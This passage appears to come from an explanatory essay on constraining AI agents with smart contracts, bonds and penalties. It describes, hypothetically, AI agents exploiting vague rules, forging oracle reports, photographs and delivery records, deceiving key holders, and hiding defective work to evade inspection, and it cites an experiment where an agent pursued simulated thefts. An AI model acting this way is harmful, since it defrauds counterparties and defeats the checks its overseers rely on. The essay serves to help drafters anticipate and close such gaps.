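A more capable AI is better at finding gaps between a rule's code and its meaning. Drafters can use the same ability to find and close gaps before they deploy the rule, but they have to find them before the constrained AI does. Capability makes no difference to a simple ceiling, because a payment of $1,001 exceeds $1,000 whoever proposes it. A rule that payments must be "reasonable" is much easier for a capable AI to exploit, since it can write a persuasive justification for almost any amount.

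On balance, I expect capable AI to make it harder to ensure that a contract receives true facts from outside its code, because the code acts on a single report and a forger can choose which oracle to attack. White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* describes a theft in which the attacker forged a price report, so that a lending platform valued a small amount of collateral at billions of dollars. A capable AI could look for weak oracles on many platforms at once or forge photographs of a finished roof. It could also help honest people by comparing the photographs with delivery records and other evidence. Facts that the contract can read directly, such as its own balance, are unaffected.

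Greater AI capability most undermines the requirement that a party has no way around the code, because each new skill, such as writing software or persuading staff, can open another route. An agent whose only connection to the world is a checked payment tool has few such routes, but it is also less useful, so its operator will be tempted to give it more access.

If nobody holds a key to upgrade the code, there is none for an AI to obtain, however capable it is. An AI also has almost no chance of guessing a private key, because properly made keys are random and there are far too many to try. But it could deceive a person who holds a key, as the thieves did at Drift. A check that runs on an operator's own computers lacks a blockchain's protection, so the operator has to keep the AI agent away from the passwords.

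### Penalties for a system that owns nothing

A $10,000 bond deters a roofing contractor because he wants to keep the money. An AI agent may have no money of its own, no career and no fear of prison. Whether a penalty affects its choices depends on what its training and instructions have led it to pursue.

If the contractor has an agent order the insulation and tells it to maximise the firm's profit, it may count the bond as a possible loss, just as he would. If he tells it only to finish the roof on time and under budget, the thin insulation looks like a $6,000 saving and the agent may not consider the bond. In a16z crypto's experiment, the agent gave up on some thefts when it needed a simulated profit of $10,000, but was more persistent when the threshold was $100. It could not keep the money in either case, but the threshold affected its behaviour because it was part of the task.

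Even an agent that takes the bond into account may be able to breach the contract more cheaply than a person could. At a 70% chance of a bad report, cheating costs an average of 7,000, more than the 6,000 it saves. If the agent hides the thin insulation well enough to reduce that chance to 40%, the average cost falls to 4,000, less than the saving. It might also deceive the surveyor with forged delivery records for a few dollars, instead of paying a bribe of 20,000.

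One possible way to deter an AI agent from breaching a constraint is to give it an account and take money from it after a breach. This works only if the agent values the balance, and an agent trained to value money has a new reason to get it by other means. The operator could also refill the account or replace the agent with a new copy that has no record of breaches, whereas a bankrupt contractor cannot so easily start again as a different person.

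It makes more sense to take the bond from the operator than from the agent, because the operator cares about money and decides what the agent can access. The bond can then reduce breaches even if the agent has no information about it. Suppose extra checks cost the operator $2,000 and cut the chance of a breach from 20% to 5%. If the operator loses a $10,000 bond for every breach, the checks save it $1,500 on average and are not worth buying. A $20,000 bond raises the average saving to $3,000, so the operator buys the checks.

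A bond has two other uses that do not depend on anyone's motives. The money compensates the café owner whether or not the agent meant to cheat her. A smart contract can also withdraw the agent's permission to spend after a bad report, which stops further payments from that account even if the agent does not care about losing access to it.

A company of the kind Bayern described, run by a program with no human members, might have nobody with an incentive to avoid losing the bond. Its customers could then count only on the money it had locked up before they dealt with it.
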